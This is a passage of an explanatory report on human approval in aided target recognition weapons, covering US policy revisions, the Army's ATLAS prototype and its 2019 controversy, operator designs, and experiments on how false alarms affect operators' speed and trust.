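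It is hard to tell how strict the senior review has been. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which calls the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. Human Rights Watch also reports that a Pentagon official, when asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through it, would not comment on individual weapons. The process may have discouraged risky proposals, developers may have avoided it by keeping an operator in the selection step, or the reviews may have been secret.

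### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text by December 2026.

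The memorandum gives little indication of what a new version would contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and that users can monitor and correct, but it does not mention human approval of individual targets. Seven weeks after the order, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

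Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace of the policy revision. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a software targeting recommendation. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

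Congress may turn part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee put the review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defense bill in June. The draft is more detailed than the directive about what operators need, requiring that they be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of how it selected targets, so that investigators could compare what the software marked with what the operator did. The draft assigns much of the checking to the operational testing office that reported the Longbow's faults, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it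 later in June.

### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy also does not clearly require someone to approve each target. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, gives the British standard of November 2024 as "appropriate human oversight". Wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. "Control" sounds stricter than "judgment", but in some contexts suitable involvement apparently ends at launch, since Britain's Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armored vehicles by itself.

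The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants firmer limits. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and also those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would have limits on their targets, area and duration of use, and people would have to be able to intervene. Better software might make a weapon's effects predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the ban on targeting people would still apply.

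States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic lists the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Israel among the countries that consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding agreement. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Cove reports that in September 2025, 42 states jointly told the expert group conducting the talks that its draft was good enough to start negotiations. The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and as of December no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

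### Whether law or performance drove the shift

The basic legal duties hardly changed while the Pentagon moved from automatic to aided recognition, so the dates do not support the idea that lawyers forced the change. Protocol I was already a few years old when US programs of the 1980s set out to build software that could work alone. By 1997, 15 years before Directive 3000.09, Ratches and colleagues were describing aided recognition as the current objective. Testers had by then learned how many false alarms the software gave.

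The 2005 Advisory Board study connects the two explanations. Dougherty argues that the software's technical faults led to limits on autonomous use under the rules of engagement and the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and against whom force may be used, and the Uniform Code is the criminal law for US service members. The study does not explain why criminal law was involved. Presumably the concern was that a court-martial can try only people, so someone might have to answer for an error they could not have foreseen.

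On this account, the legal limits would loosen as the software improved. Dougherty expected research to reduce them over time and warned against using them as an excuse to stop exploring the technology. Yet the same study, in explaining the kill chain, treats targeting as strictly a human decision without mentioning error rates. The panel did not reconcile the two positions. It may have thought that a person should always choose what to attack, but that better software could do more of the work of finding the chosen target again.

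Performance therefore seems to have caused the original shift, with law helping to determine how much error was acceptable. The same law did not stop states using automatic weapons against incoming missiles, which are easier to identify than a tank among trucks and leave no time for a person to respond. Since 2012, though, policy has given developers a separate reason to keep the operator. A weapon that waits for someone to select the target avoids the senior review, and would still have that advantage if its software became very accurate.

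Others hold that the law requires human judgment however accurate the machine becomes. One argument is that proportionality requires weighing civilian deaths against a military gain, that this is a moral judgment for which someone must answer, and that a program could identify every object perfectly without making it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate draft, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried about the new rewrite because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he too thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of the human into law.

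The usual reply, that a commander can exercise this judgment in advance, is convincing when the targets are distinctive and the area is empty. An officer who sends a weapon to attack radars in an empty desert for 20 minutes has already considered the target, the likely harm and the military gain. If the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the duty to choose means that limit civilian harm might even be a reason to use it. The reply is much weaker for an attack on a tank near a village, where a bus may arrive or the crew may surrender after the officer has decided.

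The argument from judgment depends on whether the person confirming the target can exercise judgment. A gunner with two seconds and a blurred image may satisfy a rule that a person must press the button, but cannot weigh the harm to people in the next house.

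## How a cue becomes a shot in an aided system

How much a gunner can see before firing, and for how long, depends on how designers divide the work between gunner and machine. ATLAS, a US Army prototype for tanks and other armored vehicles, is a well-documented example. Army engineers explained the design to reporters in March 2019, and the Army demonstrated a working version at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October 2020.

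The 2020 version had an infrared camera, recognition software, a touchscreen, and a 50-millimeter cannon in an unmanned turret. According to the defense news outlet C4ISRNET, the operator sat in a second vehicle behind the first, connected by long cables, as a safety measure for a planned live firing.

### From the scan to the trigger

The camera on top of the turret rotates and continuously scans the surroundings, while software searches the images for possible targets. The main part of the operator's screen shows only what the gun is pointing at. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*, the engineers said the crew would still search for themselves, by watching the same video or by putting their heads out of the hatches to look and listen. The crew could also switch ATLAS off.

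When the software detects something, it adds a still picture to a column on the left side of the touchscreen. The crew can delete an entry or add an object that the software missed. In 2019 the engineers called these entries "objects of interest" and had to stop themselves from saying "targets". Donald Reago, the director of the Army's night-vision laboratory, gave the example of a cue for a person who seems to be carrying a weapon. The soldier would have to decide whether that person was hostile.

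At Aberdeen, a Breaking Defense reporter saw a column of dummy soldiers, dummy vehicles and a real pickup truck. A still infrared picture may not show how such a truck is being used. The engineers planned a later version that would also rank the targets by priority for the operator.

The reporter chose an object by releasing the safety and touching its picture. The turret, 20 yards away, turned to point the gun at the object. The fire-control system also selected the ammunition: for infantry, a burst of shells that explode in the air, or for a vehicle, a single armor-piercing round. At this point an operator can change the settings or break off, losing only a few seconds. But in the demonstration the safety came off before the gun turned, so by the time the operator had a close view of the object, one press could have fired the gun.

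Touching a picture also moves the operator's view. *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) reports that soldiers in laboratory trials of a virtual version easily lost track of where they had been searching. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its previous position. Without it, a soldier who checked a false cue could lose both time and their place in the search.

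The operator then looks through the gunsight, which is the most detailed close-up sensor available, according to the 2019 description. Confirmation should happen at this step. Until then the operator has had only a still picture, and the object may have moved since the camera took it. Through the gunsight, the operator can examine the object live and decide not to fire. The engineers described no lock that would block the trigger until the operator had looked, so an operator under fire could skip the check.

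In an Abrams, the Army's current tank, the gunner also has to measure the distance to the target with a laser. Neither outlet's account of the 2020 prototype mentions a separate ranging step, so the fire-control system presumably measured the distance itself. The operator still depends on that measurement, because a shell that bursts at the wrong distance may miss.

Finally, the operator fires, the only step no one can undo. Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer at Picatinny Arsenal, said in 2019 that the gunner would have to hold down a palm switch first, or the firing pin would never reach the weapon.

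An Abrams crew already divides the work in a similar way. The commander scans, picks a target and can turn the turret toward it. The gunner centers the target in the sight, selects the weapon, enters the ammunition type into the ballistic computer, measures the range and fires. But when the commander turns the gun, a trained person has already judged the object worth attacking, and the gunner then checks it. With ATLAS, the first judgment may come from software that cannot tell whether anything is hostile. The Army also hoped to combine the commander's and gunner's jobs, so the same person would choose the picture and check the sight, and might carry a mistake from the first look into the second.

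### Three targets in the time of one

The Army's main claim for ATLAS is that a crew can engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. The claim appears in the caption to an official video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), which gives no method, test conditions or error rate. When reporters at Aberdeen asked how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew, officials declined to answer.

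In February 2019, before the prototype existed, the Army announced that it wanted a system at least three times faster than the manual process, Inside Defense reported that month. The figure in the video may be a goal that engineers later met, or just the goal repeated.

It can't have come from soldiers firing the prototype, because when the Army made the video in late October 2020, none of the 44 soldiers who had tried the system had fired live ammunition with it. Most of them had used a virtual gunner's station with a headset, a copy of the touchscreen and a 3D-printed controller. C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020) describes how the testers fed simulated targets into this station. The recognition software did not run. The testers set the accuracy of the cues and watched how soldiers performed with perfect cues and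 with less accurate ones.

That is a good way to study how people react to errors, and the station also recorded the soldiers' performance. But any speed measured there would depend on the error rate the testers chose. A soldier who receives only correct cues spends no time rejecting false ones, and the real software might produce many false cues.

It is also unclear whether the claim allows time for a careful look through the gunsight. The sources give only "seconds" for a trained crew, so the times in this example are invented. Suppose a crew needs 12 seconds per target by hand and 4 seconds with ATLAS. If the gunner spends 3 of the 4 seconds judging the object, everything else has to fit into one second, and almost any further gain in speed would have to come from a shorter look. Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, said in 2019 that he wanted to find out how fast the system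 could work.

### The 2019 controversy and the change of name

ATLAS originally stood for "Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System". The public learned of it in February 2019 from a notice on a federal contracting website inviting companies and universities to submit ideas to the Army. Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* quotes the Army as wanting to develop "autonomous target acquisition technology". The notice also described vehicles that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process".

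Within hours of the posting, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was contacting the Army to prevent what he feared would be a "firestorm" of bad publicity. The Army had apparently not told his center about the project, according to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019).

On February 26, Quartz reported on the notice under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, called the program a significant step toward them. But Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy, expected a person to make every decision to fire. He compared ATLAS to the light that warns drivers when a car is in their blind spot. The notice mentioned automating only "parts of the fire control process".

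Much of the disagreement came from military vocabulary. The Army applies "lethality" to anything that makes a weapon more effective, including a better camera, and "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to someone. In that sense, software that helps a gunner aim helps to "engage" a target. The quoted sentence didn't make clear which meaning the Army intended, and Russell read the words as most people would. He said that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy.

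By March 1 the Army was changing the notice. An Army official told Defense One, in *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), that the defense secretary's office had "suggested" the changes, and the Army was also drafting new talking points. The revision was an extra paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* prints in full. In it, the Army placed all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions under Directive 3000.09, promised to check the program's uses of AI against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards, and said that nothing in the notice changed policy.

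Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder* reported that the Army did not change the original wording. The new paragraph was also less reassuring than it may have sounded, because the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The engineers made a firmer promise in interviews that week, saying that ATLAS would be physically unable to fire by itself.

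News reports still used "Automated" in the program's name in March 2019, but the Army's video of October 2020 used "Aided", which kept the acronym. The video's caption does not explain the change, but the controversy is the obvious reason, and Reago's remarks support it. He had worked on recognition software for 30 years and said the Army had always preferred "assisted" to "automated" because "automated" played down the role of people. The gunner's role does not seem to have changed with the name, since the engineers had said from the start that a human would decide whether to fire.

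### How easily the approval step could go

Russell's more serious objection, beyond the wording, was that even if a person had to approve each shot, the Army could easily remove that step, which made ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name". If a machine can already find an object, aim at it and choose the shell, the only step left is the order to fire.

The engineers replied that they were not building an autonomous weapon and that the palm switch would prevent one. Reago said that in 30 years he had spoken to almost all of the Army's senior leaders and that none had proposed removing the human. He added that the crew would take part at several points instead of pressing a button at the end. But Breaking Defense pointed out that a small motor could press even a purely mechanical switch.

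The 2020 prototype weakened the mechanical argument. Its operator sat in another vehicle, so the command to fire had to travel by cable to an unmanned turret. The Army had disabled the firing button for visiting reporters. The command may still have traveled on a separate circuit that the recognition software could not reach, but neither account of the demonstration mentions one.

Jette at least partly contradicted Reago's account of the leadership. In May 2019, two months after Reago's interview, Jette described an experimental turret to an Army association: "I flip it on. It hunts for targets and then goes and kills them." *Top US Army official* (Field, 2019) reports that he made similar remarks that October. For engineering reasons, he wanted to build one complete automatic chain first and add places for a person to interrupt it afterward. He expected a thousand problems in joining the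 functions if teams built them separately.

Army sources said the turret would use ATLAS. Jette also told Breaking Defense, in *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019), that the human controls would be in place before anyone loaded ammunition, and that there would "always be a man" involved. Even so, his method supports Russell's point. If engineers add the approval step to a machine that already works without it, they can return to an earlier version by removing the step. Russell seems to be right about the engineering, and the remaining barriers are policy and the Army's preference for keeping soldiers in charge. Ryan McCarthy, then the Army's under secretary, said a person was needed to understand the context, and did not expect that to change in the near future.

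### Approve, veto or approve once

Jette's remarks also show that "a man in the loop" can refer to different designs. The table separates three of them.

| Design | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts each target before the shot | The weapon does not fire | ATLAS |
| Veto | Can stop an attack within a limited time | The weapon fires | Aegis in automatic mode |
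| Approve once | Accepts a target or a list, and the weapon then completes the attack | Before approval, the weapon does not fire; after it, the attack continues | Jette's five-target plan |

The first two designs may have the same screen and software, but they behave differently if the operator is distracted or the link to the weapon breaks. An approve design misses a chance to fire, while a veto design fires anyway, perhaps at the wrong object. Designers therefore use a veto mainly where a late shot is likely to be worse than a mistaken one.

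On Aegis, the US Navy's air-defense system, a sailor normally presses a button to launch an interceptor. In an emergency, the crew can change a setting so that the computer launches by itself unless they switch it off. The faster the incoming missile, the less time they have to intervene. With that setting, Aegis could shoot down a crewed aircraft as well as a missile.

In Jette's version of "approve once," the machine identifies five targets and proposes an order. A person authorizes the list, and the gun engages only those five. If each shot took four seconds, the last would come 20 seconds after the approval. By then the crew of the fifth vehicle might have climbed out to surrender. Jette did not say whether the operator could stop the sequence halfway. The same question applies to drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone after a pilot has chosen the target.

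Jette called this arrangement "on the loop", but people also use that phrase for supervised weapons such as Aegis in automatic mode, so readers can't tell from it whether a weapon waits for permission. He also suggested that an officer might look at drone video and clear a platoon of robots to fire on a whole group of targets. The officer might never see the targets directly, but Jette wanted the screen to show a real image of each one, not just a dot.

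Russell objected that if a person authorizes an attack on a group, the algorithm makes the recognition and firing decisions. That is a fair description when the officer has only outlined the group, because the software would then decide which vehicles belonged to it and could include a passing truck. It overstates the machine's role when a person has accepted each object in a list of five pictures, since the machine's task is then to keep track of which object is which.

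### ATLAS after 2020

The Army planned to fire the ATLAS gun in June 2020, then postponed the test until late that year. A photo caption on The Dead District (2021), a military blog, says the prototype fired live ammunition in 2021 at Project Convergence, an Army technology exercise. In November 2022, the sensor appeared on an Abrams tank at the next Project Convergence, in California. Photographs in The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* show the tank carrying laser equipment that scores hits in mock battles. The official description still said the system would allow three engagements in the time it takes to complete one.

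The public record of ATLAS seems to stop there, with no sign that the system reached ordinary tank units. In August 2025 Mathew Wilson, who leads the Army's research on recognition for small drones, said that aided recognition had "not yet been fielded". He may have been speaking only of drones, because the Longbow radar on the Army's Apache already classifies targets for its crew.

### Squad drones and a robotic machine gun

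Wilson's project gives aided recognition to squads on foot. Soldiers now have to watch a drone's video for long periods. In the new system, the drone takes off, flies to an area, searches it and sends back what it detects without further human control. The detections appear on a map application that soldiers already carry. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial at Fort Irwin, California, in which forward observers used the system to search beyond their line of sight. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader, called it a "game changer", especially if a soldier could choose which target to nominate for attack.

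This is an approve design, but the confirmation takes place away from the weapon. An ATLAS gunner checks the object through the sight of the gun that will fire, while a soldier who nominates a target from a drone's picture may be asking a mortar or artillery crew to fire at something the crew cannot see. If the squad accepts a false cue, the crew may have no image to check for the error. The drone has one advantage over a tank in that it can circle and follow the object while the soldier decides.

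The Marine Corps has chosen a system that automates more of the steps before an operator's decision. *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (TechSpot, July 2026) reports a $6.2 million prototype contract for the Bullfrog M240, a robotic machine-gun mount made by Allen Control Systems. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator for permission to fire. The weapon is meant to shoot down drones cheaply, and the Army and Navy are already deploying versions of it.

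With ATLAS, the operator picks an object from a list before the gun turns. The Bullfrog picks and tracks a target before the operator has to decide anything, so the operator has no earlier chance to reject it. The gun's effective range is 800 meters, which a drone flying at 40 meters per second would cross in 20 seconds. If the drone arrived with several others, the operator would have much less time for each.

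TechSpot argues that the final button press means little when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. That may be too harsh for a drone in an otherwise empty sky, where a brief look could be enough. But the manufacturer's footage shows the gun switching from aircraft to ground targets, and TechSpot saw no sign of software that would stop it from marking people. An operator would then have to judge, with the gun already aimed, whether a person was a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

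## How false alarms set the operator's speed and workload

How long an operator can spend confirming a target depends partly on how many cues the software produces and how many are wrong. Each false cue takes a few seconds to reject, which leaves less time to examine real targets. Once operators learn how often the software is wrong, they may also start to ignore its cues, or stop assuming that an area without cues is empty. Researchers have studied these effects since at least 1980, mostly with simulators and still images.

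### Cue precision

Cue precision is the number of hits divided by the total number of cues (hits plus false alarms). *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) used an Army and NASA simulation of a scout helicopter to compare two kinds of recognition software. The single-sensor system used only a thermal camera, while the fused system combined the camera with the Longbow radar.

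With the fused system and a high threshold, one scan of an area containing six vehicles gave an average of 3.6 hits and 0.6 false alarms. Its precision, the share of cues that were real vehicles, was therefore 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.6), or 86 percent. With the single-sensor system and a low threshold, the same area gave 5.4 hits, 50 percent more, but also 19.8 false alarms, for a precision of 21 percent.

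De Maio and Becker chose these error rates in advance, so the figures do not show how well any real system worked. They are still useful for seeing how precision depends on the number of targets. If an area holds N targets, the software detects each one with probability P, and a scan gives F false alarms, then:

precision = (N × P) / (N × P + F)

The table applies this to the four settings in the simulation.

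| System and threshold | Detection probability | False alarms per scan | Precision, 6 targets | Precision, 10 targets | Precision, 14 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, high | 0.6 | 0.6 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Fused, low | 0.9 | 4.5 | 55% | 67% | 74% |
| Single-sensor, high | 0.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| Single-sensor, low | 0.9 | 19.8 | 21% | 31% | 39% |

Within each row, the software and its threshold stay the same, and precision rises only because there are more vehicles to find. With no vehicles in the area, every cue would be false. A crew that spent the morning near an armored column and the afternoon over a valley with few vehicles would find the same software much less trustworthy in the afternoon.

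The table also shows that adding the radar as a second sensor cuts the false alarms from 19.8 to 4.5 per scan while the detection probability stays at 0.9. Raising the single-sensor system's threshold cuts them to 3.6, but the system then misses four vehicles in ten.

### What confirmation does to search speed

Dougherty's 2005 study for the Air Force includes a formula for the time that false alarms cost. It describes an aircraft that searches a wide area and has to stop searching whenever it checks a detection. If a is the search rate in square kilometers per hour, f the number of false alarms per square kilometer and T the time in hours needed to check one, then:

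effective rate = a / (1 + a × f × T)

If an aircraft searches *a* square kilometers per hour with *f* false alarms per square kilometer, an hour of searching produces *a* × *f* false alarms. If each takes *T* hours to check, checking them adds *a* × *f* × *T* hours, so the whole job takes 1 + *a* × *f* × *T* hours. The formula assumes that the check is always correct and that real targets are too rare to take up much time.

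The study's worked example uses a search rate of 4,000 square kilometers per hour, with checks that take one to five minutes. With one-minute checks, the effective rate is about 59 square kilometers per hour at the radar software's low threshold (1 false alarm per square kilometer) and about 1,714 at its high threshold (0.02 false alarms per square kilometer). With five-minute checks, the rates fall to about 12 and 522.

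This combination is only illustrative, because the study does not combine its search rates with its measured false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rates come from images with 0.3-meter resolution. A radar covering thousands of square kilometers per hour would probably take coarser images, on which the software did worse.

When false alarms are frequent, a faster sensor hardly helps. At one false alarm per square kilometer, doubling the search rate to 8,000 square kilometers per hour would raise the effective rate by less than one square kilometer per hour, because checking alarms already takes almost all of the aircraft's time. Halving the checking time to 30 seconds would nearly double the effective rate. A clearer display or a better close-up camera could therefore help more than a wider scan.

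The best threshold depends on whether the searcher has to cover a fixed area or can keep moving. If each check takes a minute, searching 100 square kilometers takes about an hour and 40 minutes at the low threshold and three and a half minutes at the high one. Someone who has to clear that area before troops enter it may accept the longer search to find 90 percent of the targets instead of 50. But a searcher who can always move on to new ground finds about 16 times as many targets per hour at the high threshold, because they cover 29 times as much ground.

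Sending a second aircraft to check detections would let the first keep searching, but the second might not keep up. At one false alarm per square kilometer, the first aircraft would produce 4,000 detections an hour, on average about a kilometer apart. If the second had to fly over each one, it would need to fly at 4,000 kilometers per hour. At 0.02 false alarms per square kilometer, it would need to fly at about 566 kilometers per hour, roughly the speed of a slow jet.

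The Advisory Board concluded that cueing might make image analysts more productive but would not reduce their workload. It found that the Air Force was using only a small fraction of the Global Hawk drone's capacity because analysts could not keep up, which suggests that commanders could fill any time the software saved by ordering more images. The Board also thought that the displays of the time often replaced one kind of confusion with another, and that this was one reason analysts resisted the software.

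### Twelve aviators in a simulated helicopter

De Maio and Becker used a simulation to measure how twelve Army aviators who flew the Apache attack helicopter worked through the cues. In each trial, the simulated helicopter rose from behind cover, scanned an area for vehicles and dropped back out of sight. The aviator then sent a list of the targets' types and positions. The area held 0, 6, 10 or 14 targets, along with rocks, dead trees, wrecked vehicles and a cow, any of which the software might mark by mistake.

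In the manual condition, the aviators pointed the thermal camera themselves and measured the distance to each target with a laser, so the helicopter had to stay in view until they finished. With either aided system, the camera scanned the area automatically, so the aviator could order the helicopter down as soon as the scan ended and review the detections from behind cover. A program simulated the recognition software by marking objects at random, using probabilities the researchers had set, and it labeled the type of a detected vehicle correctly 60 percent of the time.

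The helicopter was exposed for an average of 258 seconds in the manual condition and 37 to 61 seconds with the aided systems, a reduction of more than 75 percent. The discussion in the same report gives the manual time as over six minutes, without explaining the difference. Exposure time did not depend on which aided system the aviator had or how its threshold was set.

That last result suggests that the automatic scan, more than the recognition software, kept the helicopter out of sight. A camera that recorded the area without marking anything would also have let the aviator descend early and study the pictures. The experiment did not include such a camera, so its results cannot separate the benefit of the scan from that of the software.

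The total time needed to build and send the list better measures what the cues contributed. The fused system saved more than 50 seconds, or about 20 percent, compared with manual search. The single-sensor system, which gave more false alarms, did not save significant time. Aviators using it did about as much work as in manual search, but they did most of it from a safer place.

Accuracy hardly changed across the three conditions, and the aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 targets overall. They accepted slightly fewer false targets with the fused system, and most of those they accepted were wrecked vehicles that looked like working ones. But the simulation left little room for improvement, because the vehicles stood still, their heat showed up clearly and no one was shooting. De Maio and Becker expected aiding to improve accuracy more in poor viewing conditions.

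Lowering the threshold made the whole task longer, mainly because aviators had more detections to process. The average time per detection fell because the lower threshold added many rocks. Aviators could reject a rock faster than they could accept a tank, since they did not have to label the rock.

The display made this worse. It showed up to 18 detections as small pictures, in groups of six, which the aviators could accept or reject quickly. Any further detections appeared only in the full set of 92 camera frames, which the aviators had to step through. With the single-sensor system at its low threshold, an area containing six targets produced an average of 25 detections, so some real targets could appear only in the frames. Aviators spent more than twice as long on the frames as on the small pictures but processed fewer targets in the frames.

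Part of the burden of false alarms in this simulation therefore came from correctable design choices. De Maio and Becker blamed the limit of 18 on the memory and processing power of the flight hardware then available, and recommended small pictures for every detection. They also noted that aviators had to reject each false alarm explicitly so that the researchers could record it. A display that treated an ignored detection as rejected would have saved time. The low threshold's one advantage was that fewer targets went entirely unseen.

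The aviators' ratings fit the Board's view of workload. On a scale where 7 was best, they rated workload at 4.8 for manual search, 5.1 for the single-sensor system and 5.7 for the fused system. Only the fused system was clearly better than manual search. They gave both aided systems 6.6 for exposure time, compared with 2.5 for manual search, but thought only the fused system had more tactical value.

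### Cues that did not save time

Three years later, Air Force researchers tested cues from real software on real radar images. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 observers looked for a Scud missile launcher in images from an F-15E fighter's radar. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. Every image contained the launcher, a truck of similar shape and a communications van. The observers saw 180 images with boxes marking the software's four strongest detections, and the same 180 images without boxes.

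On average, the boxes did not change accuracy or speed. Observers found the launcher 79 percent of the time in both conditions and took about five and a half seconds. They rated their confidence at 4.4 out of 6 with the boxes and 4.1 without. By the definition above, the boxes had a precision of only 17 percent, because the software put one of its four boxes on the launcher in just two-thirds of the images.

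The averages hid large differences between images.

| | No boxes | Boxes on no vehicle | Boxes on launcher and truck | Boxes on all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher found | 79% | 71% | 80% | 88% |
| Seconds per correct answer | 5.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Confidence (1 to 6) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When all four boxes were false, observers did worse than without boxes, and in the most cluttered scenes they took 14.5 seconds instead of 8.6. Observers were more accurate when the boxes marked all three vehicles, but the gain in speed was not statistically significant. Precision was 25 percent in both of the last two columns, yet accuracy was 8 points higher when a false box fell on the van instead of on a bush. See and colleagues thought the observers might trust software more if it could at least tell vehicles from vegetation.

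A weakness of this comparison is that each of the last three columns covers 60 images, while the first covers all 180. The software probably failed to mark any vehicle in images where the vehicles were faint, and people may have found those images harder even without boxes. On open ground, observers found the launcher in every image where all the boxes were false, but in only 86 percent of those where all three vehicles had boxes, which also suggests that the sets of images differed. The claim that entirely false cues are worse than none is plausible, but comparing the same 60 images with and without boxes would have tested it better.

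Earlier experiments that See and colleagues review suggest how many false alarms people can tolerate. In a 1986 test by Jauer and colleagues, also with radar images, people detected 67 percent of targets without cues. They did no better with software that gave three false alarms per image, but they detected 90 percent with one false alarm per image and 93 percent with none. Fulkerson (1980) marked every target and added one, four or eight false alarms. People were significantly faster and more accurate than without cues only when there was one false alarm. Participants found more than four false alarms distracting, but they were uneasy when there were very few, perhaps because they suspected the software of missing something.

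The results on speed are less consistent. In a ship identification experiment, software that was right 90 percent of the time improved people's accuracy but saved only about 0.3 seconds per ship. Entin and Entin (1997) found that people made more accurate decisions with an aid but took about 25 percent longer, possibly because they stopped to read its supporting information.

None of these experiments found a saving close to the tenfold cut in acquisition time that Ratches cited in 2011. The nearest result is the four- to sevenfold drop in exposure in the helicopter simulation, and the automatic scan may account for most of that drop. The tests behind Ratches's figure may have measured only part of the task, such as the time until a person first looks at a target. An aid could greatly shorten that time and still leave the person to reject the false cues, check the real ones and label them.

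### Compliance and reliance

In those experiments the operator had only one job. In a vehicle, the person who receives the cues may also be talking on the radio or controlling a robot, so errors in the cues can affect those tasks too. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when the machine gives an alert, from reliance, which is not acting when it gives none.

Suppose a gunner wears a belt that vibrates toward possible targets while also steering a robot on a second screen. If the belt often vibrates when there is no target, the gunner may start to respond late or not at all. This drop in compliance makes the gunner shoot less well. If the belt often stays still when a target is present, the gunner can no longer treat stillness as a sign of safety and has to keep checking the gunsight. This drop in reliance leaves less attention for the robot. In theory, then, false alarms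 should mainly harm the task the cues support, while misses should mainly harm the other tasks.

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested this with 24 students in a simulated armored vehicle. The Army was then planning a vehicle with a crew of three and no one assigned full time to its robot, and an earlier analysis had suggested giving the robot to the gunner. In each 15-minute run, the students looked for ten hostile targets along a route while using the robot to find other targets and answering a spoken question every 33 seconds. They received each cue both through a vibrating belt and as a mark on a small diagram of the vehicle.

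Half the students had cues prone to false alarms, and half had cues prone to misses. Chen and Terrence scored each type of cue on 20 occasions and made both types correct on 12.

| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 2 | 10 |
| Reliability (share of occasions correct) | 60% | 60% |
| Cue precision | 56% | 100% |

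On average, students found 66 percent of the hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone cues and 55 percent with the miss-prone cues. With only 12 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Students with perfect cues in an earlier experiment had found more than 80 percent, so the first group, which also had a cue for every hostile target, ignored or failed to use many of its cues. The second group had cues for only two targets in ten, so they must have found more than half of their 55 percent without a cue.

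The results of the robot task only partly supported the theory. When students drove the robot by remote control, the hardest version of the task, they found 77 percent of its targets with the false-alarm-prone cues and 64 percent with the miss-prone ones, as the theory predicts. When the robot drove itself between stops, they found fewer with the false-alarm-prone cues, 64 percent compared with 74 percent. When they only had to watch its video, they found 91 percent with either type of cue.

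A clearer pattern appeared when Chen and Terrence divided the students by how well they said they could focus and switch their attention. Students with high scores did better on both gunnery and the robot task when the cues were prone to misses than when they were prone to false alarms. Chen and Terrence infer that these students trusted their own searching and often disregarded the false-alarm-prone cues. Students with low scores did better with the false-alarm-prone cues, apparently because they followed the cues and assumed there was no target when no cue came. That assumption did them little harm when the software missed nothing, but it hurt their performance when the software missed eight targets in ten.

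These differences might explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Some had found that false alarms and misses harmed separate tasks, while Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance and harmed both tasks. The explanation is tentative because the experiment was small and relied on people's opinions of their own attention. Still, the same threshold may suit one gunner and not another. Asking gunners whether they trust the cues might not reveal who needs which setting, because the two groups of students reported similar trust.

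### The 70 percent figure

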